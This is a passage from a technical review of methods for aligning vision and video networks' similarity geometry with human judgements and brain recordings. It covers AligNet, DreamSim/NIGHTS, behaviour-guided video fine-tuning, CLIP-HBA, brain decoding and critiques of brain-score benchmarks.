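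So the human choices improved some distances that they had not directly constrained. A plausible reason is that colour and style seldom decide a THINGS triplet, so the map shrank the directions that track them, and those directions also separate pictures within a category. But the experiment makes the effect look larger than it typically is, because its pairs were the most extreme disagreements and it told participants to ignore superficial visual features, which the unfitted teacher seems to emphasise. On ordinary fine triplets in Levels, where participants could use any criterion, the same two versions of ViT-B scored 60.0% and 57.0%.

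The training procedure also contributes. The unfitted SigLIP teacher correlates at only 0.226 with the 118-image arrangement, but the students trained to copy it reach between 0.366 and 0.540, so reproducing the teacher's distances can't explain all of their correlation. Training on triplets with two pictures from one cluster probably emphasises the differences between clusters, which also matter to people.

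AligNet is best described as giving the students a human-corrected version of SigLIP's geometry. The correction is large for broad categories, but the finer distances depend more on SigLIP, the sampling and each student's original training. It's unclear how far the result still is from human geometry, because Muttenthaler and colleagues plot a noise ceiling for THINGS accuracy but not for the correlations.

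AligNet also improved one-shot classification in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. But this is weak evidence that human-like distances are useful, because most of the gain also appeared with the unfitted teacher. Fitting the teacher to human judgements gave a further, smaller improvement in 80 of 110 combinations.

### DreamSim's judgements of similar pictures

Two earlier studies retrained networks on a very different kind of human judgement. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) wanted a measure of similarity that captured more than the colours and textures of small patches. They used text-to-image models to generate pictures of roughly the same subject that differed in pose, perspective, colour or the number of items. People saw a reference picture and two variants, and picked the variant more like the reference.

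The resulting dataset, NIGHTS, has about 20,000 triplets. Fu and colleagues kept only those on which six to ten people agreed unanimously, so human disagreement barely limits the accuracy a model can reach. This filtering also removes information about how large a majority chose each answer, which AligNet tries to recover with soft labels.

The DreamSim loss for one triplet is

$$\max\bigl(0,\;0.05-(d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{chosen}})\bigr)$$

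where d_chosen is the cosine distance from the reference to the variant that people picked, and d_other is the distance to the variant they rejected. The loss falls to zero once the rejected variant is at least 0.05 farther away. If the chosen variant is at 0.20, the loss is the same whether the other is at 0.30 or at 0.90. Each judgement also compares only two of the three pairs, since nobody says how similar the two variants are to each other. Training on NIGHTS therefore constrains distances less than AligNet does, and even less than ordinary odd-one-out answers, which place one pair above both of the others.

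### What NIGHTS improved and what it harmed

In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks retrained on NIGHTS become better at other tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and learns small corrections to them.

The clearest gains were in counting. Retrained networks beat the originals in 35 of 36 comparisons at estimating the number of objects in a picture from its nearest neighbours. Sundaram and colleagues suspect this is because many NIGHTS triplets vary the number of objects. The retrained networks were also better at finding a shop's picture of a garment from a customer's photograph, and at choosing examples to help a multimodal language model classify images. For tasks that require a prediction at every point in the picture, Sundaram and colleagues added features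 from individual patches to the training. This improved 16 of 20 results for marking out objects and 27 of 36 for estimating depth.

Classification of natural photographs mostly got worse. Results on specialised pictures, such as medical and satellite images, were mixed, and most changes were small. The paper's abstract describes performance on other tasks as "widely preserved", which overstates the results on natural photographs. A likely reason for the losses is that training on NIGHTS places pictures with the same pose and colours close together, even when they show birds of different species, which a species classifier has to separate.

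More training on NIGHTS didn't always help either. Performance on the garment task rose quickly, then declined after about 1,000 steps, but stayed above the original network's.

To check whether any set of triplets would do, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the training with equally large sets from three other sources.

| Triplets | What distinguishes the pictures | Effect on counting and garment search |
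|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | Pose, layout, colour, number of objects | Largest improvement |
| BAPPS | Blur, compression and other distortions of small patches | Little change |
| ImageNet | Class labels, with no similarity judgements | Little change |
| THINGS | Kind of object | Worse overall |

The gains therefore depend on what people judged. The THINGS result fits the failure of direct fine-tuning in the AligNet experiments. It doesn't show that THINGS judgements are useless, because Sundaram and colleagues used only 13,900 of the 4.7 million judgements, treated each one as certain and used no teacher model to extend them to other images. The tasks they tested also depend on details that THINGS participants had little reason to consider.

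*Beginning with You* (2025) also suggests that the content of the judgements matters. It used NIGHTS at the start of a network's training instead of the end, and found the largest improvements on benchmarks whose objects overlap with those in NIGHTS.

None of these tasks compares a network's distances with a human dissimilarity matrix, so better counting or image search doesn't show that the geometry became human-like. The results do add to the earlier doubts about a single fixed set of distances. A person sorting objects by kind would put two sparrows together whatever their poses, while a person comparing variants of one picture might put a perched sparrow closer to a perched finch than to a sparrow in flight. Training on THINGS and training on NIGHTS push networks towards different human judgements of the same birds.

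## Training video models on choices, on distances, or on both

AligNet and DreamSim train networks on choices, which shapes the distances only indirectly. A training objective can also target the distances directly. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning*, trained video models on choices, on distances, and on both, then scored each model on its choices and its distances. They call their method behavioural geometric supervision.

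### The clips and the judgements

The 250 clips last three seconds each and show people doing everyday things, such as crying, laughing, drumming or cooking. Garcia and Isik showed 245 participants three clips at a time and asked them to choose the odd one out, focusing on what the people in the clips were doing. This gave 49,484 judgements. The researchers held out 50 clips for testing, so 24,096 judgements involved only training clips and 368 involved only test clips. The remaining 25,000 or so presumably mixed the two sets.

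The human similarity of two clips is the fraction of triplets containing both in which people kept them together. If two clips met in four triplets and people kept them together in one, their similarity is 0.25. This calculation doesn't use a model like SPoSE to pool information across triplets. The average training pair appeared only 3.6 times. Among the test clips, 637 of the 1,225 pairs appeared at all, about 1.7 times each, so most of the human distances in the test are based on one or two answers.

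The tally does contain real structure. *A Large-Scale Study of Social Scene Judgments* (Garcia and Isik, 2025), an earlier analysis of judgements on the 200 training clips, found that the human similarities resembled activity in brain regions involved in social perception. But the distance test is much less independent than the picture-arrangement tests of gLocal and AligNet, because the same 368 answers determine both the accuracy and the human distances.

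### A loss for choices and a loss for distances

Both losses use the cosine distance d, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Suppose people keep clips i and j together and reject clip k. The triplet loss is

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\bigl(0,\;d(i,j)-d(i,k)+0.2\bigr)$$

This is DreamSim's loss with a margin four times as wide, so it also falls to zero once the rejected clip is far enough away.

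The RSA loss compares whole sets of distances. At each RSA step, the program samples 24 clips and lets six of them move. It collects the distances for every pair that includes at least one of the six, up to 123 pairs, and drops any pair that people never judged. Then it computes

$$L_{\text{RSA}}=-\operatorname{corr}(d_{\text{model}},\,d_{\text{human}})$$

The correlation is Pearson's, after both sets of distances have been rescaled to mean zero and variance one. Spearman's wouldn't work here because a small change in a distance usually leaves the ranks unchanged, which gives the training procedure no direction in which to improve. The RSA loss adds comparisons across triplets but no new human data, since the human distances come from the same choices. It can penalise a model for placing a and b farther apart than c and d even if no triplet compared the two pairs, as in the four-object example,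 where the choices left that comparison open.

The combined objective is

$$L=0.7\,L_{\text{triplet}}+\beta\,L_{\text{RSA}}$$

The RSA term is active at only six evenly spaced steps in each pass through the data, and its weight β rises from 0.3 to 0.7 over 50 passes. Earlier papers also trained networks on distance matrices. *Representational Distance Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015) trained a network's internal layers to match the distances in another model, and *Training the Untrainable* (2024) aligned two networks using cosine distances and Pearson correlation, which Garcia and Isik also use. Garcia and Isik, however, take their target distances from people.

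Garcia and Isik train with low-rank adaptation, the technique used for the NIGHTS experiments. They add a correction to each attention layer, where a transformer combines information from different parts of the video. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices of rank 16, which together contain 24,576 adjustable values for a 768-by-768 weight matrix, instead of 589,824. In TimeSformer, a video transformer trained to name actions, under 2% of the parameters can change (1.9 million of 123 million). Unlike a linear map on the final features, these corrections affect how the network processes the video from its early layers onwards.

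### How far the choice loss moves the distances

The clearest comparison uses V-JEPA 2.1, which was trained without labels to predict missing parts of videos. Explained variance in the table is the squared Spearman correlation between the model's distances and the human distances on the test clips. The last row is a control trained on a language model's representations of human-written captions instead of the similarity judgements.

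| Training of V-JEPA 2.1 | Explained variance | Correlation | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.24 | 63.9% |
| Both losses | 0.165 | 0.41 | 70.7% |
| Triplet loss only | 0.158 | 0.40 | 69.3% |
| RSA loss only | 0.131 | 0.36 | 65.5% |
| Captions | 0.123 | 0.35 | 67.2% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives a starting accuracy of 57.6%, which the appendix lists for an older V-JEPA model.

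The triplet loss alone produced over nine tenths of the gain in explained variance from using both losses. It also improved the distances more than the loss that targets them directly did. So training on choices can bring a network's distances closer to human ones, even for clips outside the training set.

The coarse targets may be one reason the RSA loss did worse. With fewer than four appearances per pair, a pair's tally depends heavily on which third clips were shown with it. Two fairly similar clips will look dissimilar if each triplet contained an even closer match for one of them. The triplet loss avoids this problem because it uses each answer together with the three clips shown.

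*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* helps explain why choices can work so well. For cosine distance, the paper proves that consistent answers to every question of the form "is i more similar to j or to k?" determine all the distances in the limit of many densely spaced points. But 200 clips give 3.9 million such questions, and the 24,096 training judgements directly answer at most 1.2% of them. The proof does not cover clips that nobody judged. Much of the structure that carried over to the test clips must therefore come from what V-JEPA 2.1 had already learned.

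The caption control also brought the distances closer to the human ones, though less than the human choices did. Before any training on the judgements, the best caption-based language model explained more variance (0.134) than the best video model (0.124), although participants saw no captions. Garcia and Isik tested whether training on people's choices mainly taught TimeSformer what a caption would contain. They used the distances from both kinds of model to predict the human ones. Training increased the variance that TimeSformer shared with the language model, but also the variance that only TimeSformer explained.

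### How close to the ceiling?

Garcia and Isik compare the explained variance with a ceiling of 0.213, and the model trained with both losses would reach more than three quarters of that ceiling. To get the ceiling, they repeatedly split the votes for each pair in half, correlate the halves, correct for the halved sample size, and square the result. The ceiling measures how much variance a second, equally noisy set of human answers would explain.

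A model's predictions don't have to be noisy, so a perfect model could do better. In standard test theory, a model's correlation with noisy data can be at most the square root of the data's reliability, so its explained variance can be at most the reliability itself, which here is √0.213, or about 0.46. This figure may be too high for the full test, since Garcia and Isik calculated it only from pairs with at least two votes. Even so, a score of 0.165 could be well short of human geometry.

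### When the two scores disagree

Garcia and Isik also applied both losses to other models, including CLIP and VideoMAE. CLIP is an image model, so they averaged its features over seven frames of each clip. VideoMAE learned by reconstructing hidden parts of videos.

| Model | Explained variance | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 → 0.172 | 60.1% → 71.7% |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 → 0.162 | 63.6% → 74.5% |
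| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.058 → 0.165 | 63.9% → 70.7% |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 → 0.124 | 66.8% → 64.6% |
| CLIP | 0.127 → 0.156 | 69.4% → 67.8% |

Explained variance rose in all five models, but the appendix shows that accuracy fell in VideoMAE and CLIP. *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception*, a conference abstract (Garcia and Isik, 2026), nevertheless reports that training improved both measures, and names CLIP, VideoMAE and TimeSformer as examples.

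The two scores can move in opposite directions even when they come from the same answers. Suppose people judged two triplets, a-b-c and d-e-f, and paired a with b and d with e.

| Pair | Human similarity | Model before | Model after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| ac | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| bc | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| de | 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| df | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ef | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

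Before training, the model gets both triplets right, but it rates the pair de, which people kept together, as less similar than ac and bc, which they separated. Its Spearman correlation with the human similarities is 0.41. After training, de ranks as the most similar pair and bc has dropped, so the correlation rises to 0.62. But ac is now slightly closer than ab, so the model gets the first triplet wrong and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order within each triplet, while the correlation also depends on the order across triplets.

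Something similar may have happened in CLIP and VideoMAE. Garcia and Isik's procedure makes this more likely, because they kept the version of each model that explained the most variance in held-out training judgements, regardless of its accuracy.

But the drops are too small to establish this. With 368 test triplets, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 2.4 points. CLIP lost 1.5 points and VideoMAE 2.2, or roughly six and eight triplets. These two also had the highest starting accuracies of the five models, and a model whose high score is partly luck will tend to score lower the next time.

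The gains in explained variance for CLIP and VideoMAE are also uncertain. CLIP's correlation with the human distances rose from 0.36 to 0.39, and VideoMAE's rose from 0.29 to 0.35. Each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.04 if the 637 test pairs were independent, but many pairs share a clip, so the actual error is probably larger. V-JEPA 2.1's rise from 0.24 to 0.41 is much harder to attribute to chance.

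The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the losses. On V-JEPA 2.1, using both losses beat using the triplet loss alone by only five test triplets and 0.007 in explained variance. The TimeSformer results seem to support the combination more strongly.

| Training of TimeSformer | Explained variance | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.102 | 63.6% |
| Both losses | 0.162 | 74.5% |
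| Triplet loss only | 0.146 | 70.7% |
| Triplet loss only, 6% more constraints | 0.157 | 66.6% |
| RSA loss only | 0.121 | 63.9% |

Garcia and Isik added the version with 6% more constraints to check whether the combination does better only because it receives more training signal. This version explained almost as much variance as the combination but was eight points less accurate. They conclude that the RSA loss contributes something that extra triplets don't. But the extra triplets also lowered accuracy by four points compared with the ordinary triplet loss. Adding so few constraints should hardly matter, so the drop suggests that accuracy can vary by several points between training runs. The appendix gives a single result for each version and no spread over repeated runs.

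The RSA loss alone raised TimeSformer's explained variance by 0.019 but gave it one more correct test triplet overall. Among the untrained models, V-JEPA 2 and a convolutional network called Slow-R50 both explained 0.087 of the variance, but their accuracies were 60.1% and 67.9%. Each measure is therefore only a rough guide to the other, at least with a test this small.

### Tests beyond similarity judgements

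Garcia and Isik also tested whether the trained models had become better at tasks other than judging similarity. One task was to predict people's ratings of how intimate, pleasant or intense each scene was, whether one person dominated, and whether the people were communicating. They fitted a linear model to predict these ratings from the video model's features for the training clips, then tested it on the held-out clips. For TimeSformer, training on similarity improved the predictions of pleasantness and dominance most and barely changed those of intensity.

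The improvement suggests that people use some of these properties when they compare scenes, but simpler cues could also explain part of it. In their earlier analysis, Garcia and Isik found that intimacy was the best single predictor of human similarity judgements, largely because it tracked whether a clip contained children. A model could therefore improve by getting better at detecting children.

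A harder test used PHASE, a dataset described in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It has 500 animated clips of two simple shapes moving among walls and objects. The shapes may cooperate to move an object, pull it in opposite directions, or ignore each other, and the task is to classify their relationship as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Accuracy on the 100 test clips was 55% with the original V-JEPA 2.1 and 81% after training with both losses. That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the animations contain no faces, babies or kitchens that the model could use as cues.

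Garcia and Isik call this a zero-shot test in the appendix, but they trained a classifier on the model's features for the other 400 clips. They did the same for the original model, so the comparison is still fair. They put average human accuracy at about 83%, which would make the trained model nearly as good as people. Ying and colleagues report 89% in a newer experiment with 200 participants, just above the model's 95% confidence interval (72% to 87%).

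Training on similarity didn't damage the models' ability to recognise actions. On UCF101, a benchmark with 101 kinds of action, a linear classifier scored 95.8% with the original TimeSformer and 95.7% with the similarity-trained version. With V-JEPA 2.1, the score rose from 78.2% to 80.3%.

All of these tests fit a new readout to the features, so they measure how easily information can be extracted and give weaker evidence about the distances. A linear classifier can compensate for a stretched space by changing its weights, as the second layer did in the two-layer network. The jump on the animated shapes shows that training on people's choices made useful social information easier to extract, but it doesn't show that the model places the animations at human-like distances from one another.

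Garcia and Isik also mapped which parts of each frame most influenced the model. Their examples are the five clips whose maps changed most with training. In these, the original V-JEPA 2.1 relied mainly on one spot, often a single person's torso or limbs, while the trained version relied on a wider area that included faces, hands and both people. They did not measure how much faces or hands influenced the model. Across all 250 clips, the maps from before and after training correlated at 0.82 on average, so in a typical clip the model still relied on mostly the same places.

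## Brain recordings as an outside test

In nearly all the tests so far, the human distances came from people's judgements of similarity. For networks trained on THINGS choices, comparisons with SPoSE or VICE are also partly circular. Brain recordings avoid this problem because people look at one picture after another without having to pick the odd one out. The distances between the resulting patterns of brain activity therefore don't depend on how people approach that task.

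Functional MRI (fMRI) locates brain activity to within a few millimetres by tracking changes in blood oxygen, but these changes take several seconds. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head. It tracks activity from one millisecond to the next but shows only roughly where the activity occurs. RSA can compare either kind of recording with a network.

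### CLIP-HBA

*Shifting Attention to You* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP on human similarity data alone and then compared it with MEG recordings. The trained network, CLIP-HBA, learns to output the 66 SPoSE coordinates of the object in a picture.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space. Zhao and colleagues give the text encoder the names of the 66 SPoSE dimensions, such as "metallic" or "wood-related", and get 66 vectors, D₁ to D₆₆. If V is the vector for a picture, the output is

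$$e=(V\cdot D_1,\;V\cdot D_2,\;\dots,\;V\cdot D_{66})$$

Training minimises the squared differences between these 66 numbers and the object's SPoSE coordinates. For a picture of metal armour, the trained network gives its highest values to "metallic", "body-related" and "weapon-related". This target constrains the network's geometry much more than choices do, because a network that reproduced every coordinate would have exactly SPoSE's distances.

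The training adds small corrections, similar to low-rank adaptation, to the last two of the image encoder's 24 layers and to the last layer of the text encoder. It does not change the first 22 image layers.

Zhao and colleagues held out the 48 objects for which people had judged every possible triplet and used them for testing. The Spearman correlation with the human dissimilarity matrix was 0.32 for the original CLIP and 0.78 for CLIP-HBA. But the original CLIP was scored on its last layer of 768 numbers and CLIP-HBA on its new 66-number output, so part of the gain comes from the readout. Taking dot products with 66 vectors is a linear map, and in the gLocal experiments a linear map alone greatly improved the same CLIP model's distances.

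A fairer comparison uses NIGHTS, the dataset in which people chose which of two variants looked more like a reference picture. The table shows the fraction of test triplets on which each model agreed with people. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Features | Original CLIP | CLIP-HBA |
|---|---|---|
| 768-number layer | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 66-number output | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The 768-number layer improved by seven points, so training also changed the network's own features. This is a little surprising, because NIGHTS triplets mostly differ in pose, layout and colour, while the SPoSE coordinates mostly describe kinds of object. But NIGHTS measures only choices, and the 0.78 is still the main behavioural result on distances. We don't know how much of it would remain if we compared the two 768-number layers.

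The improvement on the 48 held-out objects began to level off after only about 100 training objects, which is surprisingly few. CLIP probably already encoded most of what the SPoSE coordinates describe, so training changed the emphasis on existing properties more than it added new ones.

### A match that comes late

Researchers make a dissimilarity matrix from MEG by training a simple classifier to tell from the sensor readings which of two pictures a person was seeing. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the distance between the two pictures. They repeat this at each moment to get a series of matrices that shows how the brain's geometry changes after a picture appears.

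Zhao and colleagues tested CLIP-HBA against four MEG datasets. One contains responses to the THINGS photographs. The other three, with 20 participants each, contain responses to 36 colour pictures of objects without backgrounds, 48 sharp black-and-white pictures, and 48 blurred ones. CLIP-HBA matched the recordings better than the original CLIP in all four datasets, measured by the area under the curve of correlation over time.

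On the THINGS photographs, CLIP-HBA did slightly better than the SPoSE embedding itself. This mainly shows that SPoSE's distances resemble the brain's, because the network had learned to reproduce SPoSE's coordinates for most of these objects. The other three datasets are more informative about the network because SPoSE has no coordinates for their pictures, so CLIP-HBA had to extend what it had learned. Its distances were closer than CLIP's to those in the brains of people who had never done the odd-one-out task for the study. But the MEG comparison, like the behavioural one, probably matches CLIP-HBA's 66-number output against CLIP's last layer, which is a different kind of layer. It is therefore good evidence that the output became more human-like, but weaker evidence about the layers beneath it.

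The match consistently peaked 300 to 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Signals in about the first 200 milliseconds mostly reflect simple properties such as orientation and colour, while information about what the object is tends to emerge later. THINGS participants typically took 2.8 seconds to answer, long enough for their choices to depend on that later information. One would therefore expect training on their choices to produce a late peak.

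CLIP-HBA has one fixed set of distances per layer, while the brain's distances change from moment to moment, which limits what the result can show. A red apple and a red ball might evoke similar activity at 100 milliseconds and quite different activity at 350. No single set of distances can match both stages, so matching the late one doesn't show that the network reaches it through steps like the brain's. The training left the first 22 image layers unchanged, so it can't have made early processing more human-like.

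### Finding the picture from the brain signal

Brain data can also be used to check whether human-aligned networks make it easier to work out what someone was looking at. Rajabi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain*, mainly with EEG, which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ten people saw a rapid stream of THINGS pictures, each for 100 milliseconds.

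Rajabi and colleagues froze each image network and trained a second network, the brain encoder, to turn a brain recording into a vector close to the image network's vector for the picture the person had seen. They then tested the encoder on recordings for 200 pictures of new kinds of object, checking how often the nearest of the 200 picture vectors was the right one. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

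The table compares the original networks with versions retrained on NIGHTS, as in DreamSim. SynCLR learned from computer-generated pictures, OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and the ensemble combines the features of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. The last column shows results for a person whose recordings were not used to train the brain encoder.

| Network | Correct picture, same person | Correct picture, new person |
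|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 20.6% → 41.9% | 9.3% → 10.2% |
| SynCLR | 44.2% → 58.4% | 11.0% → 12.4% |
| CLIP | 28.6% → 42.5% | 7.9% → 11.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 36.2% → 49.6% | 8.6% → 10.8% |
| DINO | 46.0% → 54.2% | 11.4% → 11.5% |
| Ensemble | 47.3% → 55.0% | 12.9% → 12.8% |

Retraining on NIGHTS helped every network when the brain encoder was trained and tested on the same person. When it was tested on a new person, only CLIP and OpenCLIP improved significantly. With MEG recordings from four people, average accuracy also rose for all six networks, for example from 8.3% to 17.7% for DINOv2.

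gLocal, which uses THINGS odd-one-out choices, performed about as well as the original networks. So did Harmonization, a method that trains networks to rely on the parts of a picture that people find important. Rajabi and colleagues suggest that brief viewing favours NIGHTS, because people at first register mainly shape, orientation and colour. Two of their analyses fit this idea. Brain encoders trained with the NIGHTS versions relied more on the first 200 milliseconds of the signal, while gLocal caused no consistent shift in timing. And the pictures retrieved with gLocal tended to be of the right kind of object but not of the right colour or orientation.

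There is a simpler possible reason for gLocal's small effect. gLocal only applies a linear map W to a picture's features v, and the brain encoder can largely cancel that map. If w is the brain encoder's output, then

$$\cos(w,Wv)=\frac{(W^\top w)\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert Wv\rVert}$$

Since ‖w‖ is the same for every candidate picture, it doesn't affect their ranking. A brain encoder for the original space could output Wᵀw instead of w and get nearly the same ranking, differing only because it would divide by the length of v rather than Wv. In the same way, the second layer of the two-layer network could undo a stretch in the first. Retraining on NIGHTS changes the image network's inner layers, and a linear step in the brain encoder can't reproduce that.

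gLocal's result is therefore not good evidence that THINGS choices fail to bring networks closer to the brain. Nor do the gains from NIGHTS show that a network's distances match the brain's, because a trained encoder stands between the two. They show that training on human judgements made the features easier to predict from brain signals.

### Training on the brain instead

If judgements and brain activity share a geometry, training a network on brain recordings should also improve its odd-one-out choices. In *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this with fMRI responses to pictures from 150 categories. They treat the categories as points in two webs of similarities, one for the network and one for the brain. Training alternates between matching points across the webs and changing the representations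 to make the webs more alike.

Accuracy on THINGS triplets rose from 43.74% to 49.94%, or from 30% to 48% of the range between chance and the ceiling, although the training included no odd-one-out answers. The brain's dissimilarity matrix had two large clusters, living and non-living things. The network's broad categories also became more distinct when it was tested on 50 categories outside the training set.

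But the gain may not come entirely from the brain's geometry. In the AligNet experiments, copying the unfitted teacher raised average accuracy by a similar amount with no brain data. Training that sharpens broad categories may improve odd-one-out accuracy whatever the source of the categories. Chen and colleagues' method also processes the fMRI signals with a trainable encoder, so the two geometries can become more alike partly because the brain's representation moves towards the network's.

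Zhao and colleagues also trained a version of CLIP-HBA on MEG. For each moment after a picture appears, it learns a different mixture of the image encoder's 24 layers so that its distances match the MEG distances at that moment. Its correlation with human judgements of the 48 held-out objects reached 0.65 at about 600 milliseconds, compared with 0.32 for the original CLIP and 0.78 for the version trained on SPoSE. However, the MEG version keeps the text encoder already trained on SPoSE, so the 66 vectors in its readout contain information from people's choices, and the 0.65 doesn't measure the effect of brain data alone.

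The researchers also trained a separate network for each of 15 people, using that person's brain recordings. On 18 new pictures, the differences between the networks correlated at 0.659 with the differences between the people's recordings. The networks had learned something specific to each person's brain activity, but it isn't clear whether this includes which pictures each person finds similar.

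### Where judgements and brain activity differ

Human similarity judgements resemble activity in the visual system, especially in its later stages. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) compared the judgements with fMRI recordings and found that activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object vision, explained them better than activity in early visual cortex did. A conference abstract, *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images*, reports a smaller difference for 100 photographs, with an average correlation of 0.36 in late visual regions and 0.28 in early ones. Those figures use brain activity predicted by a model rather than direct recordings.

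The resemblance between similarity judgements and cortical responses has limits, as the word "transcend" in Mur and colleagues' title implies. King, Groen and colleagues reported in 2019 that the two reflect different properties of object and scene categories. If so, no network can match both perfectly, and training a network on judgements might make it match some parts of the brain's geometry less well.

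*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites that study and measures the gap between similarity judgements and brain responses within individuals. Eight people whose fMRI responses had already been recorded arranged 100 photographs by similarity. On average, a person's arrangement correlated at only 0.146 with the distances between response patterns in their own visual cortex.

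Noise probably accounts for some of the gap. Chong and colleagues also used a brain encoding model for each person to predict the response at each point in visual cortex from the picture (the opposite direction from Rajabi's brain encoders). These predictions are less noisy than the recordings and matched the arrangements better, at 0.198. People with more similar brain responses did not give more similar arrangements, but eight people make only 28 pairs, too few to rule out a modest relationship.

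Chong and colleagues then adjusted the encoding models to bring their distances closer to each person's judgements. The arrangements covered too few pictures to do this directly, so they first adapted DreamSim to each person's arrangement and used it to estimate how similar that person would find about 9,000 other photographs.

| Encoding model | Correlation with the person's judgements | Change in accuracy of predicted brain responses |
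|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.192 | – |
| Adjusted with general DreamSim | 0.287 | −7.1% |
| Adjusted with personal DreamSim | 0.377 | −9.2% |

The model's match with human judgements nearly doubled, but its predictions of brain activity got worse. If judgements and brain activity had the same geometry, moving the model towards one should not move it away from the other. The loss of accuracy only suggests that the geometries differ, though. The adjustment was designed to keep the model's predictions close to the original model's, and it didn't use the fMRI recordings. The original model was already tuned to predict brain activity, so moving it towards almost any other target would probably have made those predictions somewhat less accurate.

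"Human-like geometry" could therefore mean matching people's judgements or matching activity in a particular brain region. Distances that match people's considered judgements may match late visual activity moderately well and early visual activity poorly. A low correlation with one brain region doesn't mean a network's distances are wrong as a model of judgement.

### What a high brain score is worth

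Many comparisons with the brain fit a linear map from a network's features to the recorded responses, rather than comparing distances, and measure how well the map predicts responses to new pictures. Brain-Score, a widely used set of benchmarks, ranks networks this way. As with odd-one-out accuracy after linear probing, the fitted map can hide large differences between networks.

Two networks can compute the same function and get different brain scores. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way of changing a network's weights while keeping its function fixed. The test used Brain-Score's recordings from 168 sites in monkey IT cortex, made while the animals viewed 3,200 object images. One network's score rose from 0.546 to 0.627 on held-out images, and the leaderboard's top network had an even larger change in score. These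 changes are as large as those from switching to a different architecture. A brain score therefore gives information that outputs alone can't, but it doesn't depend only on the network's design and training data.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with fMRI from ten people watching three-second videos. With a fitted linear map, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. By that standard, these models would count as fully brain-like, even though they differ greatly from one another in design and training.

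Höfling and colleagues then used RSA to test the relationships between brain regions. Activity in one person's early visual cortex is most similar to activity in another person's early visual cortex, somewhat less similar to activity in nearby regions, and least similar to activity in distant regions. Each region has its own profile of similarities to other regions, and these profiles are very consistent across people. A model layer that really resembles a region should have the same profile. Models with nearly equal scores for a region often had very different profiles, and none matched the brain's profiles as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA 2 family had the highest overall scores but did poorly on most profiles.

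RSA can also fail to show which properties a model has kept. In *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, Kamitani (2026) built an artificial "brain" that encodes five properties of an object: horizontal position, vertical position, size, orientation and colour. One model kept only the two positions, and another kept only the other three properties. Their RSA scores were 0.57 and 0.72, which suggests that both are moderately brain-like, although they have no property in common. Kamitani's alternative changes one property at a time and checks whether the change has corresponding effects in the brain and the model. The error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is chance, was about 0.02 for the properties a model had kept and 0.57 for those it had lost.

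In real fMRI data from five people, the difference between animate and inanimate things was the best match among the six main properties, with an error of 0.39, compared with 0.52 for the next best. THINGS choices also separate animals from artefacts very strongly, so a network trained on them could improve its correlation with the brain largely by getting that one division right.

*Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026), a review of the evidence, cites a 2025 study by Gokce and Schrimpf in which agreement with human behaviour kept improving as networks trained on more data, while the match with neural recordings levelled off. It also describes work by Muzellec and Kar, who tried to predict networks' features from brain activity rather than the reverse. This was harder, because the networks contain features that the recordings can't predict. A score that only measures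 how well the network predicts the brain doesn't penalise those features, but they still contribute to the network's distances between pictures.

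## The dimensions behind the choices

Kamitani knew the artificial brain's five properties in advance. Nobody has such a list for a real network or a person, so researchers have to infer the properties from behaviour. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used the same method to infer them for people and a network, so they could compare the results one dimension at a time.

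### The network as a participant

Mahner and colleagues gave the odd-one-out task to VGG-16, an older convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet images. They used dot products between the images' activations in its second-to-last layer to generate 20 million choices about some 24,000 THINGS photographs. They then fitted an embedding to these choices with a method based on VICE, and another to the 4.7 million human choices.

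The network's embedding had 70 dimensions and the human one had 68, and both were good summaries of their data. The network's dimensions captured about 84% of the variance in its own image similarities. The human dimensions captured about 83% of the variance in human similarities, or 91% of the most that noise in the data allows.

The human and network dimensions differ much more in content. Raters looked at the pictures with the highest values on each dimension and judged whether the pictures had a semantic property in common, such as being animals, or a visual one, such as being round. Most human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were predominantly visual. Mahner and colleagues found the same visual bias in a few other networks.

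The human task probably exaggerates the contrast. THINGS participants were told to focus on the object, which discouraged them from grouping pictures by colour or background, while VGG-16 had no such instruction. People who compared the same photographs by appearance would presumably produce more visual dimensions.

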